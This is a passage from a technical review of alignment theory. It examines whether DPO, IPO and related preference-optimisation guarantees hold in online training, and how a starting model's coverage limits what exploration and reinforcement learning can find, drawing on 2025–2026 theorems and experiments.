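DDRO's guarantee also doesn't cover the version people run. The method estimates how much more common a response is among rejected texts than among approved ones, and this ratio can be infinite. To prevent unstable training, Higuchi and Suzuki transform the loss, and the proof no longer applies to the result. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, avoid this by comparing approved responses with the reference policy, which they assume is a mixture of approved and rejected responses. If a share α are approved, no response can be more than 1/α times as common among approved texts as under the reference. With T = log(π_θ/π_ref), the loss for each response is

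$$\text{approved: } (1+\alpha)\log(1+e^{T}) - T, \qquad \text{rejected: } (1-\alpha)\log(1+e^{T})$$

The first expression stops increasing a response's probability once that probability reaches 1/α times its reference value. The squared error in the policy's probabilities then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N + 1/√M, where N and M are the numbers of approved and rejected responses, provided the model class contains the target distribution. Like DPO, the method therefore needs a policy class that can express this target. It also assumes the same approval rate for every prompt. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption fails when some prompts are harder than others.

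The experiments used public data, including UltraFeedback, which the reference policy did not generate. On one dataset, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 17.1% with the new method, 17.3% with DDRO and 16.0% with DPO. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate was 8.8% with the new method and 12.4% with DPO. DPO had the advantage of learning from pairs, which contain more information than separate labels.

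## Whether those proofs hold when the learner collects the data

Mohri and Zhong prove their bounds for one distribution of pairs at a time. They say the findings "remain relevant in iterative settings" because online methods also minimise a surrogate loss within each round. They prove no theorem about the whole loop and leave online exploration to future work. Their remark holds for part of their argument, but other parts need extra conditions once the data change between rounds. Below, theorems credited to named researchers are published results, and steps marked as elementary are short deductions added here.

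### What carries over pair by pair

Consider one pair of responses to one prompt. Let e be the amount by which a policy's expected ranking error on that pair exceeds the lowest error any model in the class could reach on it. Let l be the same excess for the DPO loss. In the proof of the margin bound, Mohri and Zhong first show that every pair satisfies

$$e \;\le\; \frac{l}{\beta\gamma}$$

and only then average over the dataset. An inequality that holds for each pair also holds for any average of pairs. It makes no difference who wrote the responses, provided that an annotator's choice depends only on the texts.

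The theorem therefore applies directly to each round of an online method. If D_t is the distribution of pairs that the policy π_t produces in round t, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_t}[e] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_t}[l]$$

Each average equals the policy's excess over the best model in the class plus the minimisability gap, all computed for D_t. The bounds with the margin inside the loss carry over the same way because they also start from an inequality for single pairs.

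However, D_t contains responses from π_t, while training on D_t produces π_{t+1}. The bound describes how well the new policy ranks its predecessor's responses, but users and the next round's annotator will see the new policy's own responses.

### From one policy's responses to the next

A limit on how much the policy changes supplies the missing step. Suppose that no response is more than ρ times as likely under π_{t+1} as under π_t. A pair contains two responses, so no pair becomes more than ρ² times as common, and therefore

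$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{t+1}}[e] \;\le\; \rho^2\,\mathbb{E}_{D_t}[e]$$

This step is elementary, but it loosens the bound considerably. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and γ = 2, the factor 1/(βγ) was 5, so without a minimisability gap an excess loss of 0.01 limited the excess ranking error to 0.05. If ρ = 4, the limit on the new responses is ρ² = 16 times larger, or 0.8. Any minimisability gap in the old round is also multiplied by 5 and then by 16.

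The error can grow that much. Suppose about 22% of the old policy's responses share some feature, and every misranked pair consists of two such responses. Those pairs make up 5% of the old data, but they make up 80% of the next round's data if each of these responses becomes four times as likely.

Most updates would raise the error less than this. If only 10% of responses become four times as likely, pairs of two such responses go from 1% of the data to 16%, and pairs containing exactly one go from 18% to 48%. An error of 5% could then rise to at most 27%.

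The KL penalty limits how large ρ can get. With scores between 0 and 1, the ratio bound of Wu and colleagues keeps each penalised policy within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference. Two such policies can therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. This bound tightens to e^(2d/β) if the learner's estimated score for each response changes by at most d between rounds. At β = 0.1, keeping ρ below 4 requires d to stay below about 0.07. Early estimates will often move much further. As they settle, ρ approaches 1 and the bound for one round becomes nearly valid for the next.

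The proof of Kim and colleagues' convergence theorem includes this transfer, with their coverage measure in place of ρ². The measure is at most 7.4 when the policy's weights are a distance of 1 from the optimal ones, and at most 1.2 at a distance of 0.1. This step relies on a linear model, in which accurate predictions on one policy's pairs determine the score of every response, and the same can't be assumed of a neural network.

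A developer who only needs the error rate of one finished policy can avoid the ratio by sampling pairs from that policy, labelling them and counting how many it misranks. With 10,000 pairs, the estimate is accurate to within about one percentage point. Further training would change the policy, so the developer would have to repeat the check.

### Labels that influence later data

So far the loss has been an exact average, but a learner sees only a sample. Offline theory usually assumes that the sampled pairs are independent, so that random variation in the labels tends to average out. Online, a label in the first round changes the policy, which changes the responses in the second round, so the pairs are no longer independent.

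Kim and colleagues deal with this by fitting each policy only to the newest batch. Once π_k is fixed, the pairs it produces are independent of one another, so ordinary sampling theory applies to that batch. The proof divides the permitted failure probability among the K rounds so that all of them succeed together, which adds only a log K term to the required batch size.

Methods that keep all their old pairs need a different tool, martingale concentration. For one fixed candidate model, let Z_s be its loss on the pair from round s, minus the loss expected just before that round given all earlier rounds. However the learner uses earlier labels to choose its sampler, the expected value of Z_s given those rounds is still zero. A running total of terms with this property is called a martingale. A gambler's winnings from betting on a fair coin are an example, because no rule for changing the stakes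 after each toss makes the game favourable.

Kang gives a complete proof that such averages stay close to zero. Let L be an upper bound on the loss for any pair.

1. Each Z_s lies between −L and L and has mean zero given the past. It follows that the expected value of exp(λZ_s), given the past, is at most exp(λ²L²/2) for any number λ.
2. Applying this one round at a time shows that the expected value of exp(λ(Z_1 + … + Z_t)) is at most exp(tλ²L²/2).
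3. A large total would make that exponential large, which can happen only rarely if its expected value is small. Choosing the best λ gives

$$P\Big(\Big|\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} Z_s\Big| \ge u\Big) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{t\,u^2}{2L^2}\Big)$$

The formula is the same as the standard one for independent data. If scores lie within ½ of zero, the proof sets L to log 2 + 1, or about 1.69. After 10,000 comparisons, a given model's average loss then has about a 5 in 100 million chance of being off by 0.1 or more.

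That bound covers a model chosen in advance, but the learner picks its model after seeing the labels, so the bound has to hold for every candidate at once. With a million candidates, the chance that at least one is off by 0.1 rises to about 5%. When there are infinitely many candidates, Kang uses a finite list of them, and every other candidate is close to one on the list.

Together, these pieces give a simple guarantee for an online learner. If no candidate's average loss is off by more than b, the best-fitting model has an excess loss of at most 2b on the mixture of all pairs collected so far. Dividing that by βγ bounds the excess ranking error. With a million candidates and a million comparisons, b is 0.01 with about 95% confidence, and multiplying 2b by the factor of 5 gives an excess error of at most 10%, again assuming no minimisability gap.

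The mixture contains responses from all the past policies, and the next policy may produce different ones. Martingale concentration handles the dependence between pairs but not the change of distribution, so the regret proofs need something else to handle that change. Kang again uses a density ratio. Suppose that, on pairs from the reference policy, every model with the wrong top response has an expected loss at least g above the true model's. If no response is more than ρ times rarer under the current policy than under the reference, the gap on the current policy's pairs is still at least g/ρ². This holds in every round, so enough comparisons will rule out the wrong model.

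The number of comparisons needed in this proof grows as ρ⁴/g². With scores within ½ of zero, ρ⁴ is about 55 at β = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.1. The corresponding theorem for offline data from the reference policy lacks the factor ρ⁴, so its constant is better. The factor arises because the online proof measures every error through the reference policy, so the gap is not evidence that online data are worse. Wu and colleagues also combine concentration with a density ratio, which introduces the factor e^η into their regret bound. Xie and colleagues use coverability instead, so their bound does not depend on how well the reference policy covers good responses.

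### Whether every round has the same target

Suppose the learner has unlimited labels and minimises its loss perfectly. Each round then reaches its optimum, but the rounds might have different optima.

For DPO under the Bradley–Terry model, the KL-regularised optimum minimises the expected loss whichever sampler supplies the pairs, provided the reference is fixed and the policy class contains that optimum. Chen and colleagues note that the optimum can be independent of the sampler for certain objectives. This holds for DPO because the expected loss on a pair is lowest when the policy's implied score difference equals the true one. The KL-regularised optimum achieves this on every pair, so it minimises any weighted average of the pairs' losses. The sampler only affects whether other policies do equally well, and none can if the comparisons connect all the responses. Kang proves a matching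 result for reward models: one with no excess loss on pairs from the reference policy must agree with the true scores on every response the reference can give, up to a constant for each prompt.

IPO has no such invariance, even when scores exist, because its solution depends on each response's win rate against the data-collecting policy μ. The table shows two sets of preferences over three responses. In the first, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. In the second, which no scores can produce, y₁ beats each of the others 60% of the time and y₂ beats y₃ 95% of the time. The reference is uniform, and β = 0.1 for IPO. DPO's implied scores, with y₃ set to zero, are the same for any β.

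| Preferences | Data | IPO policy: y₁, y₂, y₃ | DPO's implied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Uniform | 87.2%, 11.3%, 1.5% | 2, 1, 0 |
| Bradley–Terry | 80% y₁, 10% each of the others | 88.6%, 9.5%, 1.8% | 2, 1, 0 |
| Bradley–Terry | 80% y₃, 10% each of the others | 82.6%, 15.7%, 1.7% | 2, 1, 0 |
| General | Uniform | 36.6%, 60.4%, 3.0% | 1.13, 1.35, 0 |
| General | 80% y₁, 10% each of the others | 55.2%, 31.8%, 12.9% | 0.60, 0.37, 0 |
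| General | 80% y₃, 10% each of the others | 6.8%, 91.6%, 1.6% | 0.63, 2.17, 0 |

Under Bradley–Terry, the sampler changes the probabilities IPO assigns to the responses but not the order in which it ranks them. Chen and colleagues prove that this order is the same for every sampler whenever preferences are strongly transitive.

In the second set, which response ranks first depends on the sampler. A majority prefers y₁ to each alternative, so y₁ is the Condorcet winner. But y₂ beats y₃ much more often than y₁ does, so a large share of y₃ in the data raises y₂ above y₁. A short calculation shows that IPO ranks y₁ first only if y₃ makes up less than two-ninths of the data. DPO's ranking of y₁ and y₂ also reverses between the uniform data and the data dominated by y₁.

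Chen and colleagues prove that whenever preferences have a Condorcet winner, some sampler makes IPO rank it first, but no single sampler does so for all such preferences. The samplers in their proof give more weight to better responses, as a partly trained policy might. In the example, one step of on-policy sampling corrects the problem. Training on uniform data produces a policy that gives y₃ only 3% of the time, and if that policy collects the next batch, IPO gives y₁ 69% of the probability. A target that changes with the policy can therefore be an improvement, though under other preferences the loop may never settle. For some transitive preferences, no sampler makes IPO rank all the responses correctly.

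For general preferences, a consistency theorem can hold in every round without implying that the policies converge. The theorem compares each policy with the best one for that round's data, and the best policy may change from round to round.

Another elementary consequence is that putting a margin in the loss makes DPO's optimum depend on the sampler too, even under Bradley–Terry. With βγ = 1, the shifted loss on a pair with a true lead of 1 point is lowest at an implied lead of 1.65, and for a true lead of 2 points it is lowest at 2.88. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the two neighbouring pairs would each need a lead of 1.65, which adds up to 3.30, but the outer pair would need 2.88. No policy can satisfy all three, so the solution depends on how often each pair appears. The order of the three responses is still correct, but adding a margin to improve ranking removes the property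 that keeps the target of iterative DPO fixed.

### Gaps that change with the data

The minimisability gap also depends on the round's data distribution. In the second set of preferences above, uniform data give DPO a gap of 0.069, and even at the minimum of the loss the policy ranks y₂ above y₁, although the majority prefers y₁. When y₁ makes up 80% of the data, the gap falls to 0.024 and the policy ranks all three pairs correctly. A later policy could instead raise the gap by producing more of y₃.

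Mohri and Zhong prove that the gap vanishes under Bradley–Terry when the class contains the true scores. Their proof does not depend on how often each pair appears, so it holds in every round. Kim and colleagues say their analysis still works if the class does not contain the optimal policy, with an added error term.

The approximation gap in the margin-shifted bound tends to grow during training, because a policy that concentrates on one answer will often produce pairs containing two wordings of it. Suppose β = 1, γ = 2, labels never conflict, and the model can separate two different answers by 5 but two wordings of the same answer by only 0.01. The gap is then about 2 percentage points for a pair of different answers and nearly 100 for a pair of wordings. If the policy gives the favoured answer 30% of the time, 9% of its pairs contain two wordings of it, and the gap averages 11 points over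 all pairs. At 80%, 64% of pairs do, and the average gap is 65 points.

SA-DPO gives similar responses a smaller margin, but this does not remove the problem from the bound. Even with a margin of zero, a pair of wordings in this example would contribute 99 points. If the wordings are interchangeable, no user is worse off when the model misranks them, but we can no longer learn much from the bound about the pairs that matter.

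As a practical proxy for the gap, Mohri and Zhong measured the share of test pairs on which the learned score difference exceeded a target margin. For their Qwen model, this share was 58.0% with DPO, 63.0% with the fixed margin of SimPO and 72.3% with SA-DPO. The test pairs came from a fixed dataset, so in an online run a developer would have to repeat the measurement on each new policy's responses.

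### New pairs in every round

The offline theorem that needs no margin applies to a finite set of pairs whose labels never conflict. In an online loop, nearly every long response is new, so each round adds pairs to the set. A low enough loss on the existing pairs guarantees that the model ranks them correctly, but that guarantee does not cover the pairs added later.

The theorem formally covers all pairs in advance, because text of limited length allows only finitely many. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 5 × 10⁹³ pairs of ten-token responses. If all were equally common, the average loss would have to fall below about 10⁻⁹⁴ to guarantee that no pair is misranked.

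A more serious difficulty is that the proof reaches a low loss by scaling up the logits until the policy gives its most likely response to each prompt almost every time. This doesn't affect a fixed dataset, but in online training the same policy generates the next batch. In the earlier calculation, ranking 1,000 pairs with certainty at β = 0.1 required changing the odds between winner and loser by a factor of more than 10³¹. Two responses sampled from such a policy for the same prompt would practically always be identical, so the learner would stop receiving information just as the theorem began to guarantee a perfect ranking.

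Collecting more labels also makes conflicts more likely. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, the same pair will eventually receive opposite labels. An AI annotator that always labels a pair the same way avoids this, but it can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no scoring model can fit all three preferences.

### When the worst case cannot arise

The proof of Mohri and Zhong's negative theorem relies on a case that the assumptions of most regret theorems rule out, which limits the theorem's relevance to online learning. The proof places all the data on one pair of responses, which every model in the class scores within ε of each other, and assumes that the same response always wins. If Bradley–Terry holds and the class contains the true scores, the pair's true scores must also be within ε of each other, so neither response can always win. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the better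 response wins at most 50.025% of comparisons. Misranking the pair then adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the error, compared with 100 in the theorem.

The same assumptions lead to a bound that needs no margin, by a classical argument that takes only a few lines. A misranked pair has an expected loss of at least log 2. If a share p of annotators prefer the better response, the lowest possible loss is below log 2 by at least 2(p − ½)², while misranking adds e = 2p − 1 to the error. So l is at least e²/2, and averaging over any distribution D gives

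$$\mathbb{E}_{D}[e] \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[l]}$$

An excess loss of 0.01 now limits the excess error to 14%, compared with 5% under the hard margin. But the new limit is lower on the next policy's responses, where ρ² = 16 gives an excess loss of at most 0.16. That limits the error to 57%, compared with 80% in the earlier example.

Even if the class does not contain the true scores, a strong KL penalty limits how often near-ties can appear. Suppose the reference policy gives a set of nearly identical responses 5% of the time, and scores lie between 0 and 1. At β = 1, no penalised policy can give them more than 14% of the time, so pairs within the set make up at most 1.8% of the data. At β = 0.1, this argument gives no useful limit.

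The data a learner collects are less adversarial than a distribution constructed for a proof, but they are still biased. Training makes responses with high fitted scores more common, including those the model has overrated, so pairs sampled from the next policy can contain more of the model's mistakes than a random sample would.

### A margin in the model and a gap in the truth

The margin bounds and the bounded-regret theorem both require a gap between scores, but they define it differently. For Mohri and Zhong, γ is the smallest difference in fitted log-ratios between any two responses, which is βγ in score units (0.2 when β = 0.1 and γ = 2). Kang assumes that the best response's true score exceeds every other response's by at least some minimum amount. The theorem also requires a best response with such a gap under every candidate reward function, but the other responses can be tied.

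True scores of 3, 1 and 1 satisfy Kang's condition with a gap of 2, but they violate the hard margin because the last two responses are equal. The hard margin does imply the gap, because if a model separates every pair by at least γ, its top response must lead by at least βγ. A class that met the hard margin, contained the true scores and satisfied Kang's technical conditions would therefore have bounded temperature-zero regret as well as a linear ranking bound. This simple implication has little practical use because continuous networks can rarely meet either condition.

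Adding a margin to the loss cannot create a gap in people's preferences, and online it can make informative comparisons rarer. Suppose people prefer one response to another 60% of the time, which corresponds to a true lead of 0.41 points. With βγ = 1, the shifted loss is lowest at an implied lead of 0.73, which predicts a win rate of 67.5%. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference, the policy would favour the better response by about 1,500 to 1, compared with 58 to 1 under ordinary DPO. The share of on-policy pairs that compare the two responses would fall from 3.4% to 0.13%. If the early labels had favoured the wrong response, each batch would contain about 25 times fewer comparisons that could reveal the error.

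### What each guarantee needs online

| Guarantee | Condition needed online | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Margin bound on the current round's pairs | Gaps computed for that round's data | Published: Mohri and Zhong's theorem holds for any distribution |
| Margin bound on the next policy's pairs | No response becomes more than ρ times as likely | Elementary |
| Average loss close to its expected value when pairs depend on earlier labels | Bounded loss and a limited class of models | Published: Kang |
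| Ranking bound without a margin | Bradley–Terry; class contains the true scores | Elementary, from a classical argument |
| Perfect ranking without a margin | Labels never conflict; loss low enough for every pair that could appear | Published for a fixed finite set only |
| DPO has the same optimum in every round | Bradley–Terry; class contains the optimum; fixed reference; comparisons connect all responses | Elementary; false for IPO, as Chen and colleagues show |
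| On-policy DPO converges to the optimum | Bradley–Terry; linear softmax class; fresh batches above the coverage threshold | Published: Kim and colleagues |
| Logarithmic regret | True preferences in the class; one response in each pair from the reference policy | Published: Wu and colleagues |
| Bounded temperature-zero regret | Bradley–Terry; clear best response under every candidate | Published: Kang |

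## How far the starting model limits what online training can find

Wu and colleagues' regret bound for greedy sampling seems to contradict the proof by Xie and colleagues that online DPO can get stuck. Both results are correct, and both contain an exponential in 1/β. The regret bound has a factor of e^(1/β), and the failure lasts about ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds. With scores between 0 and 1, which fits both proofs, the two terms are:

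| β | Factor in the regret bound | Rounds for which online DPO can stay stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | Theorem does not apply |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | Theorem does not apply |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 6 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | 259 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 134,000 |

On this scale a learner can lose at most two points of value per round, so the regret bound gives no useful guarantee until the number of rounds exceeds the factor in the second column. The failure happens well before that. At β = 0.01, the stuck learner loses about 50,000 points in total, while the bound is more than 10⁴³ points.

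The two exponentials have the same cause. If the reference policy gives a response with probability p, making that response nearly certain adds a KL penalty of β log(1/p). This is worthwhile only if the response outscores the alternatives by more than the penalty. With scores between 0 and 1, the rarest response worth finding therefore has a probability of about e^(−1/β), which is 37% at β = 1, one in 22,000 at β = 0.1 and one in 485 million at β = 0.05. A learner that finds such a response only by chance may need about e^(1/β) samples.

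Six rounds at β = 0.05 is also far from the worst case, because in Xie and colleagues' example the scores differ by only ½ and the reference model produces the good response 8% of the time. If the scores are 1 and 0 and the good response has probability e^(−1/(2β)), then by the same argument the figure is 11,000 rounds at β = 0.05 and 74 at β = 0.1, with a shortfall of about ½.

What matters in general is the range of scores, R, divided by β. If the best response beats the worst 95% of the time, R is about 3, and β = 0.1 then behaves like β = 0.03 in the table. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, restate the failure in these terms. In the worst case, online DPO needs at least about

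$$\min\big\{C,\; e^{R/\beta}\big\}, \qquad C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

labels. Sampling from the current policy is therefore enough if the penalty is strong relative to the range of scores, or if the starting model already gives good responses fairly often. Deliberate exploration can save many labels only when neither is true.

### Few labels can still require many samples

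XPO removes this exponential from the number of labels. Foster, who also worked on XPO, and his co-authors study how much computation is needed. They treat the language model as a sampling oracle, so the learner sees a response and its features only after drawing it. A weak oracle provides samples from the starting model, and a strong one provides samples from any policy in the class. They count labels and samples separately.

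Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage makes the number of samples drawn large even with the strong oracle. They use linear softmax policies with R = 1 and at least 1/β³ features. Any learner that succeeds on all such problems must either label at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw at least about min{C, e^(1/(2β))} samples. The exponential is about 22,000 at β = 0.05 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.01.

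The construction has one good response among many poor ones. A policy in the class rarely produces that response unless its weights point almost exactly in the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features. The alternative is to sample from the starting model until the good response appears, which takes about C draws.

### Spending computation to save labels

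SpannerSampling, their algorithm, comes close to this limit using only the weak oracle:

1. Take a new prompt, draw many pairs of responses from the starting model, and compute the difference in features for each pair.
2. When a pair differs in a direction that earlier labels barely cover, obtain scores for both responses, store them, and move on to the next prompt.
3. Continue until the stored pairs cover nearly all the directions that matter to the optimal policy. This small collection is the spanner.
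4. Fit a reward model to all the scores so far. Set its predicted difference to zero for any pair that the spanner does not cover.
5. Draw a response from the policy this reward model implies, obtain scores for it and for a response from the starting model, and return to step 4.

The learner stores a pair only if it adds a new direction, so the spanner stays small however many pairs the learner draws. In step 5, the learner uses rejection sampling. It draws responses from the starting model and keeps each one with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the response's predicted score. Step 4 sets uncertain predictions to zero, which prevents a mistaken reward model from favouring responses so rare that rejection sampling would need far more than C draws.

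For a target error v, ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs

$$\text{labels} \approx \frac{R^2 d^2}{\beta\,\min(v,\beta)}, \qquad \text{samples} \approx C\,\frac{R^2}{\beta^2}\,(\text{labels})^2$$

The number of labels does not depend on C. With ten features, R = 1 and β = v = 0.1, the algorithm needs about 10,000 labels, but about 10 billion times C samples. The trained policy also takes a lot of computation to use, because every response requires rejection sampling. With C = 1,000 and 1,000 exploration rounds, the algorithm's settings require about two million draws from the starting model to estimate the normalising sum for one response. Foster and colleagues analyse numerical scores, but they expect the method to extend readily to preferences because it labels two responses at a time.

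### Why a better training objective is not enough

SpannerSampling filters the starting model's samples instead of only training a new policy and sampling from it. Foster and colleagues prove that some step of this kind is necessary. They call an algorithm proper if every response it sends for labelling comes directly from a policy in the class. Online DPO and XPO are proper, as is any method that minimises a loss and samples from the resulting policy.

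No proper algorithm can both use few labels and run efficiently on every problem in this framework, even if its running time may grow polynomially with e^(1/β). SpannerSampling can do both if its running time may grow that way. The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which holds that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that make random choices. The proof turns such a problem into a prompt. Each response corresponds to a clause of a logical formula, and the policy's weights correspond to a choice of true or false for each variable. Unless those choices satisfy a large share of the clauses, the policy almost always gives an uninformative empty response, so finding a useful sampler means solving the logic problem.

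XPO's guarantee on how many labels it needs still holds, but no efficient procedure can carry out its optimisation step in every case. This hardness result is a worst-case one for linear softmax policies and does not show that gradient descent fails on ordinary prompts.

Bonus methods look less promising once computation is counted as well as labels, because the computation they need still depends on the starting model's coverage. Xie and colleagues hoped that exploration would let a model find responses far beyond what it could already produce, and their guarantee on the number of labels holds however poor that coverage is. Exploration can still help, because samples cost much less than human judgements. Nobody would label a million pairs to find a one-in-a-million response, but a developer could filter a million samples automatically to find it, although a response with a probability of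 10⁻²⁰ would remain out of reach.

Searching through partial responses might relax this limit. If the optimal policy makes each token of a 100-token answer twice as likely as the starting model does, the whole answer is about 10³⁰ times as likely, although each token is easy to find. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm, which restarts generation from partial responses. The number of samples it needs depends on the ratio for single tokens (2 here) and not on C. The algorithm assumes that the optimal policy has a simple linear form at every token, and they regard it as a proof of concept.

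### Measuring coverage, and losing it

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a way to describe how well a starting model covers a task. Their coverage profile is the share of a target policy's responses that the starting model makes at least N times rarer:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{target}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{target}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y|x)} \ge N\right]$$

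Suppose each problem has one correct answer, which the target policy always gives. The starting model gives it once in ten attempts on 70% of problems and once in 10,000 on the rest, so Cov₁₀₀ is 30%. Drawing 100 answers to each problem and keeping the best solves nearly all of the first group and about 1% of the second, which leaves about 30% of problems unsolved. The paper proves that, in general, best-of-N sampling with about N samples falls short of the target by an amount proportional to Cov_N, so good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for it to work well. Chen, Huang and colleagues say the need for coverage is less well understood for reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO.

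Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, is a poor guide to coverage because it is an average, whereas coverage depends on rare responses. On a graph-reasoning task, the model's KL divergence from the data kept falling during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best starting point for online training.

Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee success either, because training can destroy it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues showed this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026) for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO. When every response has its own logit, a step raises that logit in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A common, fairly good response can therefore gain faster than a rarer,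 better one. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20%, a second has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%, and many worthless responses share the rest. A small step then raises the average reward but lowers the probability of the best response.

In the worst case, the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, so a handful of samples would find it. But REINFORCE drives the probability of that response down to roughly e^(−1/√v), up to a constant in the exponent, before it recovers, where v is again the target error. Training takes exponentially many steps even with exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy also allows this drop in probability.

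Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and keep replacing the reference with the latest policy. For linear softmax policies, they prove that this reaches a near-optimal policy, and that the steps and samples required grow only polynomially with the average number of draws the starting model needs to produce a best response. Replacing the reference this way can collapse a policy onto one response, but that is the aim here because success means the highest reward with no penalty. The theorems cover numerical rewards and do not apply directly to DPO.

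### Training models with and without the answer

Experiments in 2026 varied the starting probability directly. They used verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check marks each response, and not preference pairs. In August, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a particular film quotation. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to give the quotation more often and another to avoid it. The reward depended on whether the exact quotation appeared, with a penalty for length. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained it, before and after reinforcement learning:

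| Model | Taught the quotation | Unmodified | Taught to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

No model learned the quotation if it never appeared in the initial samples. (The paper says the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely", but its table shows a rise to 10.0%.) Zero occurrences in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true probability of up to about 0.03%, so training failed at very low probabilities that may not have been exactly zero.

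The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The sparse reward depended only on the final answer. The dense one gave partial credit, awarded by another language model, for reaching any of five intermediate results. These are the percentages of correct answers in 128 samples:

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
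|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the answer | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Unmodified | 3.92 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Taught to avoid it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour with almost no initial probability. But the unmodified model already solved the AIME problem about once in 25 attempts, which isn't especially rare. The model taught to avoid the answer never reached it, even though the dense reward taught it some of the intermediate steps. The quotation test supports the conclusion somewhat better. An edit-distance reward, which credits near misses, raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to nearly 50%.

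The outcome also depends on more than the starting probability. With sparse rewards, Qwen2-7B rose from 3.52% to 99.9% on the quotation, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3.92% to only 10.2% on the AIME problem.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested in November whether knowing the parts of a solution is enough. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each problem combined two to four operations, and the reward required every step to be correct. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on new problems, before and after reinforcement learning:

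| Earlier supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 |
| The same, plus 100 combined problems | 6.4 → 45.2 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 54.8 → 97.9 |
| The same, plus 300 combined problems | 75.1 → 98.8 | 19.2 → 86.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 |

All the models in the first row could perform each operation almost perfectly, but Gemma learned to combine them and neither Qwen model did. Gemma had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but according to the logs it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, possibly as few as one success in 21,000 samples. Qu concludes that reinforcement learning worked only when the model could reach some complete solutions during training. The models were small and the task artificial, but the Gemma result shows that a benchmark can miss the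 few successes that training depends on.

### When training goes beyond the starting model's samples

A common test of whether training adds anything new is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should catch up when k is large. This happened with a 14-billion-parameter model in *What Broke & Why* (2026), where training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a training run with a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept improving.

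Other results favour the opposite view:

- *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and the starting model solved one that the trained model did not.
- *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a controlled task with a limit of 256 tokens, which made the ordinary solution method too long for harder problems. The starting model solved nothing in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16.
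- *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent whose best result in two attempts was better than its starting model's best in sixteen.

These tests cannot show that the starting probability was zero. For example, a solution that appears on average once in 1,000 samples has a 77% chance of not appearing in 256. But chance is a less likely explanation when a group of problems has no success in 1,024 attempts each. At least in that task, responses that the starting model almost never gave became common through training.

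The starting model's chance of solving the hardest problem can understate what training can achieve, as long as the model solves some related problems. KARL's training data excluded every prompt that the starting model solved in all or none of 16 attempts, yet the trained agent solved some of the prompts that the starting model had never solved. It must have learned to do so from other prompts. Gemma's few successes also helped it solve problems it had never solved before. This resembles the improvement in coverage that Kim and colleagues prove for on-policy DPO.

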